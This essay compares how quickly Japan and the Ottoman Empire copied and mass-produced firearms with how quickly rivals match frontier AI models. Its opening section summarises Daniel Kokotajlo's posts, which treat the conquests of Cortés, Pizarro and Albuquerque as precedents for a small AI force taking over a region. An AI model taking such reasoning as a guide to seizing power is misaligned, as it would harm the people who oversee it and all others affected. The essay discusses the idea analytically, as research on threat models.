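# How quickly early modern societies adopted firearms, compared with how quickly rivals match frontier AI models

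## What is being compared, and when does a lag begin and end?

Handheld firearms spread across most of the world between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries. Merchants and soldiers carried them to peoples who had never seen such weapons, and many of those peoples soon fought with guns themselves. Some bought them, some copied them, and a few set up workshops that made them in quantity. Historians have dated much of this spread for Japan, the Ottoman Empire, Ming China, West Africa and Native North America, and the delays range from years to centuries.

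Artificial intelligence (AI) now shows a similar delay. A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and other developers produce models of about the same ability some months later. If a new military technology spreads quickly to outsiders, does that suggest that an AI developer's lead will also be short? The length of a lead matters to people who worry about who will control the technology. RAND, the American policy research organisation, has modelled when an early lead in artificial general intelligence would become lasting economic dominance instead of fading.

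The link to early modern conquest comes from posts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the future of AI, wrote in 2020. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) retold three campaigns. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and, with very many local allies, brought down the Aztec empire in roughly two years. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force whose technology and cunning are "better but not that much better" can occasionally take over a large region, and that an AI system might therefore do so without overwhelming superiority. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he stressed how poor the guns were. He put the reloading time of an arquebus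 at two minutes and said that the Spaniards mostly fought with swords. Readers objected that Old World diseases explained much of the success in the Americas. He added a caveat saying so, then withdrew it after reading three histories. He also warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

Arguments like this depend partly on how fast the other side acquires the advantage. Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years, so a people that took five years to field its first gunmen would have been too late. But having guns may not be enough. Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and left; he doubted that they would have conquered Mexico. Albuquerque's enemies already had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. The speed at which guns spread is therefore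 relevant to only one of the argument's premises.

Kokotajlo (2019) had earlier taken up the same premise for AI in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, arguing that a leading AI project could build up a lead of 0.3 to 3 years if it kept its discoveries to itself and suffered few leaks. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to make its first bomb. In 2021 he withdrew a key step of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to take over the world), because he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. If the leader holds 90 ideas that its rival lacks and the rival gains 30 ideas a year, the lead is three years. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, the same 90 ideas amount to less than four months. Lags for both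 guns and models are counted in calendar time, so they depend on the pace of the field as well as on the distance between the parties.

### How an arquebus works and what making one takes

In every firearm, gunpowder burns in a tube with one sealed end, and the expanding gas drives a projectile out of the other. With the earliest guns, the gunner lit the charge by holding a burning cord to a small hole near the sealed end. This worked for cannon but was awkward for a handheld weapon, because the gunner needed both hands to hold and aim it, as MLIT's *From Touchholes to Percussion Caps* explains. (MLIT is Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, which publishes explanatory texts on the country's old guns.)

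European gunsmiths developed the matchlock in the fifteenth century. A curved arm called the serpentine holds a burning cord. When the gunner pulls the trigger, the arm lowers the cord onto a small pan of priming powder, and the flash sets off the main charge in the barrel. An arquebus is a light shoulder-fired gun that usually has a matchlock. Many writers call it a matchlock musket.

A matchlock is slow to fire. The gunner pours powder down the muzzle, puts in a ball and packs both down with a ramrod. According to MLIT's *Firing a Matchlock Musket*, fine-grained powder then goes in the priming pan, under a cover that keeps it dry and prevents an accident. The gunner then clips in the lit cord, opens the cover, aims and pulls the trigger. Rain could put the cord out, its light and smell could give away a position at night, and a single sentry post could burn a mile of it in a year. The later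 flintlock needed no cord because it made a spark by striking flint against steel, and it became the main firearm of European armies from the mid-seventeenth century. A society could therefore meet a new kind of gun more than once, and each meeting started a new lag.

Making an arquebus required several crafts. MLIT's *Lock, Stock, and Barrel* describes how this was done in Japan. A blacksmith wrapped a sheet of wrought iron around a hardened rod and forged it into a seamless tube. A breech plug screwed into the rear end sealed the tube, and the smith honed the inside to an even diameter. A woodworker carved the stock. Another craftsman made and assembled the lock, which consisted of the serpentine, a spring, a catch to hold the serpentine back, and the plates around them. A society with experienced metalworkers had most of these skills before it saw a gun. But the margin for error was small,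 because the barrel and its plug had to withstand an explosion at every shot.

Gunners also needed powder and shot. Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpetre (potassium nitrate), charcoal and sulphur. Saltpetre makes up most of it and was often the hardest part to obtain. The shot was usually a lead ball, which was easy to cast if lead was available. Fighting used up both powder and shot, so even a society with excellent gunsmiths could depend on foreigners for saltpetre. As long as trade continued, people could also fight with guns for generations without having any gunsmiths of their own.

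### Frontier models, open weights and benchmarks

An AI model is a computer program whose abilities come mostly from training on examples instead of from hand-written instructions. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most parameters are weights, which set the strength of the connections inside the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a very large set of numbers, and whoever holds them can copy them at almost no cost.

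A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a model stops being one as better models appear. Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending requests to its developer's service, and the developer keeps the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Developers do not always release the training data and code along with the weights, and Bengio and colleagues note that only some open-weight models count as open source.

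Developers and outside researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks are private, while others are public, and a developer can tune a model to do well on the public ones. Estimates of how far one group of models trails another depend on which kind is used, and *How far behind are open models* reports separate figures for each. A single benchmark covers only some skills, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

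### The five events

Five events mark the spread of firearms through a society. The table defines them and gives dates for a fictional coastal kingdom, where foreign traders arrive with arquebuses in year 0.

| Event | What counts | Invented kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The society first meets the new kind of gun, through trade, gift or war | Year 0 |
| First use | The society's first well-attested use of the gun in fighting | Year 5 |
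| First local copy | Local smiths make a working gun of the new kind | Year 12 |
| Wide use | Organised bodies of several hundred gunmen, or most fighting men of a group, carry the gun | Year 30 |
| Mass production | Local workshops make complete guns repeatedly, by the hundred or more a year | Year 100 |

A kingdom might take five years to first fire a gun in battle, thirty to make guns a regular part of its army, and a hundred to be able to arm itself. Each figure is a correct answer to how long the kingdom took to adopt the gun, so a writer can make it look eager or backward by choosing among them. Comparisons between societies are misleading for the same reason when they set one society's first use against another's mass production. The order of events can also vary. Smiths may copy a gun before anyone fires one in a war, and some societies use guns widely without ever producing them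 in quantity.

The starting date needs as much care. If a shipwrecked crew had shown the kingdom a single arquebus twenty years before the traders came, every lag in the table would be twenty years longer. A society that already made older guns poses a different problem, because its lag begins when it meets the new kind, but its smiths already have experience making guns.

Economists who study technology face the same choice of events. Comin and Mestieri, in *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption*, separate when a country adopts a technology from how many units it adopts relative to the size of its economy. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) reports that over the last two centuries, slow-adopting countries have narrowed the gap in when they adopt new technologies, while the gap between rich and poor countries in how much they use them has widened. *How do new technologies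 diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, estimates an average adoption lag of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries. However, economists usually measure the lag from invention, so it includes years in which a country may never have seen the technology. A lag measured from contact leaves those years out and will be shorter for the same history.

### Adopting, replicating and lags without an end

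Adopting a technology means using it, whoever made it, while replicating it means making its equal. An adoption lag starts at contact with the technology and can be measured to first use or to wide use. A replication lag runs from the first appearance of a technology or level of capability until another party produces its equal. For a released AI model, appearance and contact fall on the same day. An arquebus could exist for decades before a distant society saw one, so the time from contact to the first local copy, or to mass production, is a better guide to how fast that society could copy it.

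Adopting a closed AI model takes minutes because a customer only has to sign up, but the developer can end that access at any time. A gun buyer keeps the gun, though he may need the seller again for powder and repairs. Downloading an open-weight model is also adoption, but it is more secure because the user keeps the model and can copy it freely, even if they can't train another. A rival that trains its own model to the same level has replicated the technology. The lags of some months that people quote for AI are mostly replication lags, so they should not be compared with the years a society took to fire its first imported gun.

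Some lags have no known end. Suppose the invented kingdom's records stop in year 60, or a neighbour conquers it that year, before any workshop has made guns in quantity. We then know only that the lag to mass production is at least 60 years. Statisticians call such a lag censored. Leaving out censored cases makes a technology appear to spread faster than it did. Imagine that rivals have matched three of five closed models, after 4, 5 and 6 months, and that the other two remain unmatched after 9 and 12 months. The three finished lags average 5 months, but the average for all five is at least 7.2 months, and that minimum rises while the two remain unmatched.

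Patchy records also distort completed lags. The first well-documented use of a gun may come years after the actual first use, which makes the lag look too long. If the earliest record of contact dates from after contact began, the lag looks too short.

There is a further difference between the two sets of dates. A gun lag dates an object: it ends when people in the receiving society carry, or make, a recognisable arquebus. An AI lag dates a level of performance. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a simple formula for it:

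gap = D − T

Here D is the release date of an open-weight model, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. If an open-weight model released in October scores 50, and the first closed model to reach 50 came out in March, the gap is seven months. The open-weight developer need not have copied anything, and the two models may differ in design, size and training data. Applied to firearms, the same rule would count a kingdom as having caught up if its archers fought as well as arquebusiers, even if it owned no guns.

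The formula gives the gap at one level of capability, and by October the best closed model may score well above 50. The gap also depends on which models have scores. Epoch AI's own estimates include only models with enough public benchmark results, so a model that a developer keeps private does not mark the start of a lag.

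## How long did Japan take to copy and mass-produce the arquebus?

Japanese smiths were making their own arquebuses about two years after they first saw Portuguese ones. Armies took another two or three decades to field gunners by the hundreds, and they kept using bows alongside guns until at least 1600. The earliest dates depend heavily on one account, which a monk wrote more than sixty years later for the family that had bought the first guns.

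### Two guns and a breech plug

In the 1540s Japan had no effective central government. The shoguns, the country's military rulers, had been losing control since the 1460s, and regional lords called daimyo fought one another for land. The monk's account, the *Teppōki* ("Account of Firearms"), dates from 1606 and is about Tanegashima, a small island south of Kyushu. Murai (2002) translates its main passages in *A Reconsideration of the Introduction of Firearms to Japan*.

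According to the *Teppōki*, a large ship carrying more than a hundred people appeared off the island of Tanegashima in the eighth month of 1543. A Chinese passenger named Gohō wrote characters in the sand to tell a village headman that the strange-looking men on board were foreign traders. Two of the traders fired their guns at a target in front of the island's lord, Tanegashima Tokitaka, who was about fifteen. He bought two guns at a very high price, practised with them every day and had a retainer learn to mix the powder.

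Tokitaka then told his smiths to copy the guns. After months of work, they got the shape right but could not close the rear end of the barrel. According to *The Korean Snap Matchlock* (Kang, 2022), Japanese smiths could make the screw-in breech plug but did not know how to cut a matching spiral groove inside an iron tube so that the plug would turn in tightly.

The next year more foreign traders arrived, with a blacksmith among them. He taught the method to a local smith, Yaita Kinbei Kiyosada, and "in a year or so" the islanders had made several dozen guns. According to legend, Yaita married his daughter Wakasa to one of the Portuguese in exchange for the secret. The smiths reverse-engineered most of the gun from two samples, but a visiting expert had to show them the rest.

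### Did guns reach Japan earlier, or by other routes?

Varley (2007), in *Oda Nobunaga, Guns, and Early Modern Warfare in Japan*, gives two reasons to distrust the *Teppōki*. It was written late and celebrates a great event in its patron's family history. It would also be surprising if Europeans had brought the first guns to Japan, since the surrounding seas were full of merchants who probably traded in gunpowder and Asian firearms.

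Writers with no stake in the family's reputation support some of the story. António Galvão, a former Portuguese governor in the Spice Islands, wrote in 1563 that three Portuguese had left Siam (now Thailand) on a Chinese junk in 1542 and that a storm had driven them to Japan. Two of their names resemble names in the *Teppōki*, although Galvão did not mention guns. Zheng Shungong, a Chinese writer, stated in 1565 that Portuguese traders had taught the people of Tanegashima to make handguns. Kang also retells a Chinese story that a man from Satsuma, in southern Kyushu, taught his Ming captors to make such guns in 1548. If it is true, some Japanese had mastered gunmaking within about five years of the first sale, whatever happened on Tanegashima.

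Murai proposes moving the first visit back to 1542. By about the end of 1544, a Spanish trader had heard of two Portuguese voyages to these islands, and if the second had been made that year, the news would have had little time to reach him. The *Teppōki* also describes an islander with an arquebus aboard a ship that sailed for China in 1544, which is too early if the smiths learned to close the barrel only that year. Murai admits that this islander may never have existed. Moving the first visit back a year also moves the second, when the blacksmith came, so copying still took one to two years.

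Evidence of older guns could change the answer much more. An official from the Ryukyu Kingdom, in what is now Okinawa, startled bystanders in Kyoto by firing a gun in 1466. Soldiers used a "fire spear", probably a kind of handgun, in a civil war two years later. *Instruments of Change* (Conlan, 2010) therefore dates the arrival of firearms to 1466. If we count from that year, Japan took almost eighty years to make the guns of Tanegashima. But the early weapons Conlan describes were primitive. Some were just three metal tubes welded together, and most shot stones. The Portuguese arquebus was a new kind of gun, so the time Japan took to copy it should be counted from its own arrival.

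In 1510, a monk gave a gun to the Hōjō, a daimyo family in eastern Japan. The family's chronicle describes it as Chinese, but Varley thinks it may have been a Southeast Asian weapon based on a Turkish design. No one knows what it looked like. If it was a matchlock, about 34 years passed between contact and the first local copy, though Varley mentions no attempt to copy this gun.

Other historians accept a date in the 1540s but doubt that one island was the only source. Gohō was probably Wang Zhi, a leader of the *wakō*, the smugglers and pirates of the East Asian seas, many of whom were Chinese by this time. According to Kang, a different Portuguese taught gunmaking in Bungo, in eastern Kyushu, and a lord in Satsuma obtained Portuguese guns through the *wakō*. Several places may therefore have started copying at about the same time. The lag would still be about as short, but this would help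 explain why guns spread across Kyushu so quickly.

The first guns may have been made in Asia. Kang cannot establish whether smiths in Lisbon, Goa, Malacca or some other Portuguese outpost made them. Soon after reaching Goa in 1510, Albuquerque praised the local guns, which had screwed breech plugs, as equal to those of Bohemia. Malay smiths later made the lock from brass because iron rusted in the damp climate, and Japanese guns had brass locks too. If Tokitaka's guns were Asian-made, Yaita was copying a weapon that other Asian smiths had been adapting for about thirty years.

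### From workshops to armies

Gunmaking soon reached central Japan. According to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, workshops were operating in several regions within a decade. Tsuda Kenmotsu, from a family of warrior monks, took one of Tokitaka's two guns to the temple of Negoro and hired swordsmiths to copy it. The merchant Tachibanaya Matasaburō set up a gun works in the port of Sakai. The shogun received a gun from Tokitaka and sent it to blacksmiths in the village of Kunitomo, where more than a thousand craftspeople eventually worked.

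These founding stories are not entirely consistent. If Tokitaka sold one of his two guns to Tsuda and gave the other to the shogun, he could not have kept both as household treasures, as he does in the *Teppōki*. In Conlan's account, the Portuguese left three guns, which would partly resolve the conflict. One of the guns Tokitaka sold or gave away may also have been a local copy.

The first recorded use of the arquebus in a Japanese battle was in 1549, when the Shimazu army of Satsuma fought the neighbouring Kimotsuki, according to the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity. That is six years after the usual date of contact. One battle is little evidence of how many soldiers had guns.

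Conlan measures this better, using the lists of wounded that Japanese warriors submitted to their commanders as evidence of service. The lists often named the weapon that caused each wound. He found 94 such documents from 1467 to 1600, recording 1,208 wounds. The first wound explicitly attributed to a gun dates from January 1563. In November of that year, the Amako family's forces wounded 33 men with guns and six with arrows in a single battle.

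| Period | Gun wounds | Arrow wounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1560s | 88 | 64 |
| 1570s | 17 | 8 |
| 1580s | 19 | 16 |
| 1600 | 132 | 33 |

Guns lead bows in the table's 1560s figures only because of the November 1563 battle, which supplies more than a third of that decade's gun wounds. Without it, arrow wounds outnumber gun wounds by 58 to 55. The figures for the 1570s and 1580s are tiny, and those for 1600 come from a single casualty list. Nearly all the documents are from western Japan, and they come from warriors who were still independent enough to have to claim their rewards. Men in a great daimyo's permanent following had stopped submitting such documents, so the lists are likely to miss many of the most organised armies. Conlan warns against using the 1560s data to trace how guns spread.

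The lists do show that one western army had a substantial number of guns by 1563, and that archers still wounded almost as many men as gunners did in the 1580s. Other evidence suggests that large, organised gun units appeared in the 1570s. The priests of Negoro had a force of 300 marksmen in that decade, and the earliest surviving rosters that divide an army into units by weapon date from 1575. The Kanto, the region around modern Tokyo, began using guns only in the 1560s.

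Adoption was uneven even among daimyo who had guns. According to *Biting the Bullet*, a study of how Japan's warlords took up firearms, many daimyo tried guns and then neglected them or used them badly. Until 1575, all the recorded actions with guns took place at defended positions, and there is almost no mention of guns in open battle. By the 1590s, guns were clearly in wide use. Brown, an American historian of Japan, credited muskets with helping about 25,000 Japanese in Korea temporarily hold off a much larger Chinese army in 1593.

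Adopting guns early did not guarantee victory. Negoro's gunners beat an army led by the brother of Oda Nobunaga, the daimyo who began the unification of Japan, but in 1585 Nobunaga's successor, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, burned most of the temple complex. Conlan argues that the priests were so preoccupied with guns that they had too few men to defend their land.

### Nobunaga's 500 guns and 3,000 guns

Popular histories often say that Nobunaga ordered 500 guns from the smiths of Kunitomo in 1549, but the story is too doubtful to use for dating Japan's adoption of firearms. If genuine, the order would put something close to mass production only six years after contact. But Nobunaga was born in 1534 and did not become head of his family until 1551, so he would have been about fifteen and without control of its resources. MLIT does not mention the order in its history of the Kunitomo workshops.

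The other number comes from the battle of Nagashino in 1575, where Nobunaga and his ally Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated the Takeda family. In the familiar version, which the Nippon Foundation repeats, 3,000 gunners stood in three ranks of 1,000 and destroyed the Takeda cavalry with disciplined volleys. Varley traces this version to Oze Hoan, a seventeenth-century author who turned an earlier chronicle into an exciting and partly fictional bestseller. The Japanese army's general staff put it into an official history in 1910.

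Ōta Gyūichi, who had served in Nobunaga's army, wrote the earlier chronicle. He put the number of guns at 1,000 and did not describe volleys, but he wrote that gunfire cut down most of the attackers. Varley considers him the more reliable source, and there is little reason to prefer Oze. Many of the Takeda probably fought on foot, and they also had guns, but not enough.

A thousand gunners are easily enough for wide use, so the correction doesn't change that date. It matters more for mass production, which this comparison sets at 100 guns a year. If Nobunaga had built up his guns steadily over the thirty years since the first copies, he would have needed 100 a year to reach 3,000, but only about 33 a year to reach 1,000. Other daimyo were also buying guns, so total output was certainly higher than his share. MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan* says smiths "quickly" made guns by the thousands,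 but it cites no workshop records or dates. Japan probably passed 100 guns a year well before 1575, but any specific year would be a guess.

### Why copying was quick, and what Japan still had to import

Swordsmiths already knew how to forge and shape high-quality iron, so once they could close the breech they had most of the skills they needed. The civil wars gave them plenty of customers. No single ruler could reject the gun for the whole country, and a daimyo who ignored it might face a neighbour who used it. According to MLIT's *Guns and the Struggle for Power*, guns also required much less training than bows, which suited the armies of foot soldiers that daimyo were then building.

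The gun also suited the way Japanese armies already fought. In Conlan's wound counts, arrows and other projectiles caused about three-quarters of recorded wounds, both in the fourteenth century and from 1467 to 1600. A commander could therefore give guns to men who did much the same job as his archers. Conlan's counts contradict *The Impact of Firearms on Japanese Warfare, 1543–98* (Brown, 1948), which described earlier warfare as mostly hand-to-hand fighting with swords and spears.

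Conlan considers organisation more important than weapons. Pikes appear in Japanese documents in 1333, but armies did not use them widely until 1467, because pikemen were effective only in units that trained together and had regular supplies. On this view, the gun spread faster than the pike partly because it arrived after regional lords had learned to tax, feed and drill large armies. That seems right for the big gun units of the 1570s, but it explains less about Yaita's workshop, which needed only a few skilled smiths and a rich patron.

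Powder still depended on foreign supplies: Wang Zhi made huge profits by bringing saltpetre to Japan from China and Siam.

The pressure to improve guns disappeared when the wars ended in the early seventeenth century. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted gunmaking, although the daimyo of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn the trade. European armies changed to flintlocks, but Japan, which had copied the arquebus in about two years, went without them for some two centuries. The matchlock remained its only type of handheld firearm until 1854.

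### Japan's five dates

The lags below start from 1543, except the lag to the first local copy, which starts from the year of the first visit (1542 or 1543). The confidence ratings reflect how well the evidence supports each range.

| Event | Date or range | Lag | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the Portuguese type of arquebus | 1542–1543 | 0 | High; a matchlock in 1510 is possible |
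| First local copy | 1543–1545 | 1–2 years | Medium; the detail comes from one late account |
| First use | 1549, or 1563 if only casualty lists count | 6–20 years | Medium |
| Wide use | 1563–1575 | 20–32 years | High for the later date, low for the earlier |
| Mass production | About 1553–1575 | 10–32 years | Low; no output figures |

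## How long did the Ottoman Empire take to adopt and manufacture guns?

The Ottomans were probably using cannon within 25 years of the first recorded cannon in the Balkans, and by 1514 about half of their elite infantry carried handguns. In the 1520s, a single foundry in Istanbul was casting more than 200 guns a year. Evidence from the empire's own account books has largely discredited the view, once held by many historians, that it was slow to accept Western weapons. The hardest part of measuring how long the Ottomans took to adopt and make guns is deciding which date to count from.

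### Guns reach the Balkans

The Ottomans' first contact with guns can't be traced to a single event the way Japan's can be traced to the sale on Tanegashima. The Ottoman state emerged in western Asia Minor in the late thirteenth century. The Ottomans were conquering the Balkans in the later fourteenth century, as guns spread through the region. *The effects of the gunpowder technology in the demise of the frontier lords* (Simsir, 2022) collects the early evidence, much of it from Gábor Ágoston, whose *Guns for the Sultan* (2005) is the main study of Ottoman firearms.

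The first known mention of cannon in the Balkans is from August 1378, when the defenders of Kotor, a town on the Adriatic, used three against a Venetian fleet. Guns were fairly common in Bosnia in the 1380s and spread from there to Serbia between 1382 and 1386. The Ottomans fought some of these peoples and recruited soldiers from others, so they may have got their first guns from enemies or allies.

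The earliest date proposed for Ottoman use of guns is 1386, when Serbian troops served in the sultan's army against the Karamanids, a rival dynasty in Asia Minor. Serbs had guns by then and probably brought some, which makes the date a reasonable guess, but it isn't based on a record of anyone firing one. It is also unclear whether the Ottomans had guns at the battle of Kosovo in 1389.

Johann Schiltberger, a crusader whom the Ottomans captured in 1396, left more direct testimony. In the sentence Simsir quotes, Schiltberger says that when some opponents held out, Sultan Bayezid I sent for more men and ordered arquebuses and platforms. Simsir takes this to mean that Bayezid formed a special unit of arquebusiers, which is more than the sentence supports. The word "arquebuses" may also be inaccurate, since it comes from an 1879 English translation and the matchlock arquebus belongs to the fifteenth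 century.

Ágoston accepts that the Ottomans used primitive cannon at the siege of Constantinople in 1394–1402. Firmer evidence comes from Antalya, on the south coast of Asia Minor, where the Ottoman chronicler Aşıkpaşazade wrote that a cannon shot killed the Karamanid ruler as he attacked the town in 1423. Simsir treats this as the first Ottoman use, but the passage he quotes does not describe it as the first. If a provincial garrison had a working cannon, the weapon was probably no longer new. The siege of 1394–1402 seems the better estimate of first use, with 1423 as the latest plausible date.

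### Siege guns and wagon forts

Cannon did little for the Ottomans at first. They had some at Thessaloniki in 1430, but they took the city with ladders, siege towers and archers. The pressure to improve their firearms came from Hungary. John Hunyadi, the leading Hungarian commander, had studied the Hussites, Bohemian religious rebels who fought from fortified wagons. Each early Hussite wagon carried about twenty men, only two of them handgunners. Hunyadi used more gunners and put small cannon on his wagons. In 1442, he destroyed much of an Ottoman cavalry force that had never met this formation. Simsir argues that the sultan's central army greatly improved its firearms after 1444.

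In his chapter of *Global Military Transformations* (Black, 2023), Ágoston agrees that the wars of the 1440s forced the Ottomans to copy Hungarian weapons and tactics, including the wagon fort. He also thinks cannon began to matter tactically in that decade.

In 1453, Mehmed II took Constantinople with the largest cannons any army had yet used. He had hired founders to cast them at Edirne, then the Ottoman capital. Orban, a Hungarian, is the best known, but Küre Ansiklopedi, a Turkish encyclopedia, also names Ali, Müslihiddin and Saruca as masters who cast the largest pieces. So the empire was making its own heavy guns by then, with foreign help. Ágoston cautions against crediting the conquest to the guns alone, because the besiegers still used stone-throwing engines, had far more men and supplies than the defenders, and faced a city that no army came to relieve.

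### Handguns among the Janissaries

The Janissaries were the sultan's standing infantry, founded in the late fourteenth century. According to Ágoston, they gradually received arquebuses from the first half of the fifteenth century. *A Contribution to the Military Revolution Debate* (Börekçi 2006) places Janissaries with firearms inside the wagon fort by mid-century at the latest. Neither source gives a year for the first handgun.

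The numbers are better for the sixteenth century. About half of the 10,000 Janissaries had arquebuses at the battle of Çaldıran in 1514, where the Ottomans defeated the Safavids of Persia. For the victory over Hungary at Mohács in 1526, one Ottoman chronicler counted 4,000 Janissary gunners, while his brother, also a chronicler, counted 10,000. The lower figure is more believable because the whole standing army, including cavalry and artillerymen, had only about 15,000 men, and 10,000 gunners would mean that nearly every Janissary had a firearm, up from half only twelve years earlier. Most Janissaries carried firearms by the middle of the century, and all of them had matchlocks by the end of Murad III's reign (1574–1595).

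Arming the whole Janissary corps therefore took more than 120 years, which doesn't seem slow beside Poland, a neighbouring Christian kingdom. Grabarczyk, in *Hand Firearms in 15th-Century Poland*, found that fewer than 1% of Poland's mercenary infantry had firearms in the 1470s. In 1496, 27% of the shooters in that infantry had them. The comparison somewhat favours the Ottomans, because the Janissaries were a select corps and most of the sultan's field army consisted of provincial cavalrymen.

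The Ottomans also adopted the flintlock fairly quickly, unlike the Japanese. Janissaries gradually took it up from the late sixteenth century, although the matchlock remained common through the seventeenth. Early flintlocks were unreliable, so some Ottoman muskets had both mechanisms.

### How the empire made its guns

The centre of production was the Tophane, the imperial cannon foundry in Istanbul, which tradition attributes to Mehmed II. Heywood analysed a register of its work from January 1522 to April 1526 in *The Activities of the State Cannon-Foundry*. In that period the foundry cast 1,027 guns, about 240 a year, plus an unstated number of siege cannon weighing about 40 tonnes in total.

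| Type of gun | Number cast, 1522–1526 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Special small guns | 15 | 75 kg |
| Small guns | 625 | 170 kg |
| Large guns | 355 | 460 kg |
| Basilisks (very heavy cannon) | 32 | 4,400 kg |

The foundry needed copper and tin to make bronze. Copper was plentiful, especially around Kastamonu in northern Asia Minor, but the empire had to buy some of its tin abroad. Luigi Gritti, a Venetian close to the grand vizier, supplied about 17 tonnes of tin between 1524 and 1526, more than the foundry received from government stores in Galata. Workers also melted down broken cannon from across the empire, old pitch boilers, and bells taken from Rhodes after its conquest.

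In the 1680s and 1690s, the Tophane was making two or three cannon a day, according to Ágoston. Its annual output weighed about 300–600 tonnes. Eighteen provincial foundries in Hungary, the Balkans, Asia Minor, Iraq and Egypt also cast guns, so the army did not have to haul every heavy gun from the capital.

Gunpowder works in Istanbul and the provinces produced 600–970 tonnes a year in the sixteenth century and 760–1,000 tonnes in the seventeenth. The Ottomans could get the ingredients from their own lands, whereas Japan had to import saltpetre. They remained self-sufficient in gunpowder until the mid-eighteenth century, as Ayduz reports in *A New Book on the Ottoman Military History*, a review of *Guns for the Sultan*.

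Handgun production is harder to measure because these sources give no annual output, but the growth of the Janissary corps allows a rough estimate. The corps grew from about 15,000 men in 1578 to 24,250 in 1593. If all the additional men received matchlocks, the government needed more than 600 extra guns a year, not counting replacements. Ágoston rejects the idea that the empire depended on imported weapons, so its workshops were almost certainly making more than 100 handguns a year by 1593, and perhaps long before. Ottoman gunsmiths made barrels from flat steel sheets coiled into a spiral, which Ágoston considers less likely to burst than European barrels with a seam along their length.

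### Did conservatism or giant cannon hold the Ottomans back?

An older view held that the Ottomans lagged behind Europe in firearms. Historians including Paul Kennedy, Eric Jones and Bernard Lewis attributed Ottoman military weakness to religious conservatism or a belief in the superiority of Islamic civilisation. Geoffrey Parker, in the 1988 edition of *The Military Revolution*, instead blamed inferior metallurgy and a preference for big artillery. The claim about big artillery grew into a theory that the Ottomans kept using clumsy giant cannon while Europeans developed lighter field guns.

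Ágoston based his reply on the accounts of foundries, powder mills and arsenals. He found that the Ottomans cast every main class of artillery and that most of their pieces were small or medium-sized. Heywood's register fits this well, since 995 of its 1,027 guns were of the lighter types. But the basilisks and siege cannon used about 40% of the bronze, so heavy artillery was still a major expense. The register covers only one foundry for a few years, and the army may have cast other siege guns in the field.

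Ottoman gun bronze contained about the same proportions of copper and tin as European gunmetal. Ágoston concedes that this doesn't settle how good the guns were, because careless casting could still leave a gun full of tiny holes. Parker revised his account in a later edition.

The religious argument is weaker still. According to Ayduz's summary, Ágoston thinks rulers and military elites decided whether to adopt firearms based on their resources, enemies and political aims. The Ottomans hired Christian founders, bought Venetian tin and copied Hungarian wagons, none of which suggests a religious objection to foreign weapons. *Firearms and Military Adaptation* (Ágoston, 2014) describes how the Ottomans kept adapting and improving the weapons they acquired.

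### When European armies pulled ahead

The Ottomans fell behind in infantry firepower during the war of 1593–1606 against the Habsburgs, the dynasty that ruled Austria and part of Hungary. In some Habsburg units, up to three-quarters of the infantry had firearms. The Ottoman commander Lala Mehmed Pasha complained in about 1603 that most enemy soldiers were musketeers on foot while most of his own were horsemen, and that men skilled with muskets were rare. Börekçi cites a count in which the Ottomans lost 63 of 83 engagements, although most were skirmishes.

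The Ottomans responded quickly to new infantry tactics. The Janissary corps grew to more than 42,600 men by 1606. A chronicler who served in the artillery described Janissaries drilling in volley fire in 1605, with three ranks firing in turn and then bending down to reload. A miniature painted at about that time shows the same technique in a fight from 1597. According to Börekçi, no Western army used volleys in battle until the 1620s, with the possible exception of the Dutch in 1600. The miniature can't prove that Janissaries fired volleys in 1597, but together the two sources make it hard to argue that the Ottomans had missed the new tactics.

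The lasting gap opened in the 1680s. Between 1683 and 1699, the Ottomans fought a European coalition on several fronts, lost most field battles and gave up Hungary. They could still take fortresses, and recovered southern Greece from Venice as late as 1715. Ágoston, whom Ayduz quotes, attributes Europe's advantage more to "better drill, command and control, and bureaucratic administration" than to better guns. By then many Janissaries were craftsmen and shopkeepers who had bought their way into the corps, and the government could send only about a third of the Janissaries on its payroll on campaign.

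Kadercan (2014) argues in *Strong Armies, Slow Adaptation* that the sultans did not reform the Janissaries because the corps had become strong enough to block changes that threatened its privileges. In his account, the Ottomans had created this cohesive standing army centuries before the great powers of Europe created theirs. Structural reform began only after the corps was destroyed in 1826. Until then, officials also had a reason to leave it alone, because its corrupt payroll had become a source of income for them, as Aksan notes in *Islam-Christian Transfers of Military Technology, 1730-1918*. Kadercan's account fits the eighteenth century better than the years around 1600, when the Janissaries were still learning new ways to fight. If he is right, the corps that helped the Ottomans adopt handguns early also slowed their later reforms.

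### The Ottoman lags

Cannon and handguns need separate dates. First contact with handguns could be as early as Schiltberger's account or as late as Hunyadi's wagons in 1442, and this uncertainty is why many of the ranges are so wide. Cannon count as being in "wide use" once they were regularly important in sieges and battles, since counting gunmen only works for handguns. Each lag is given as a range from the shortest to the longest interval that the dates allow.

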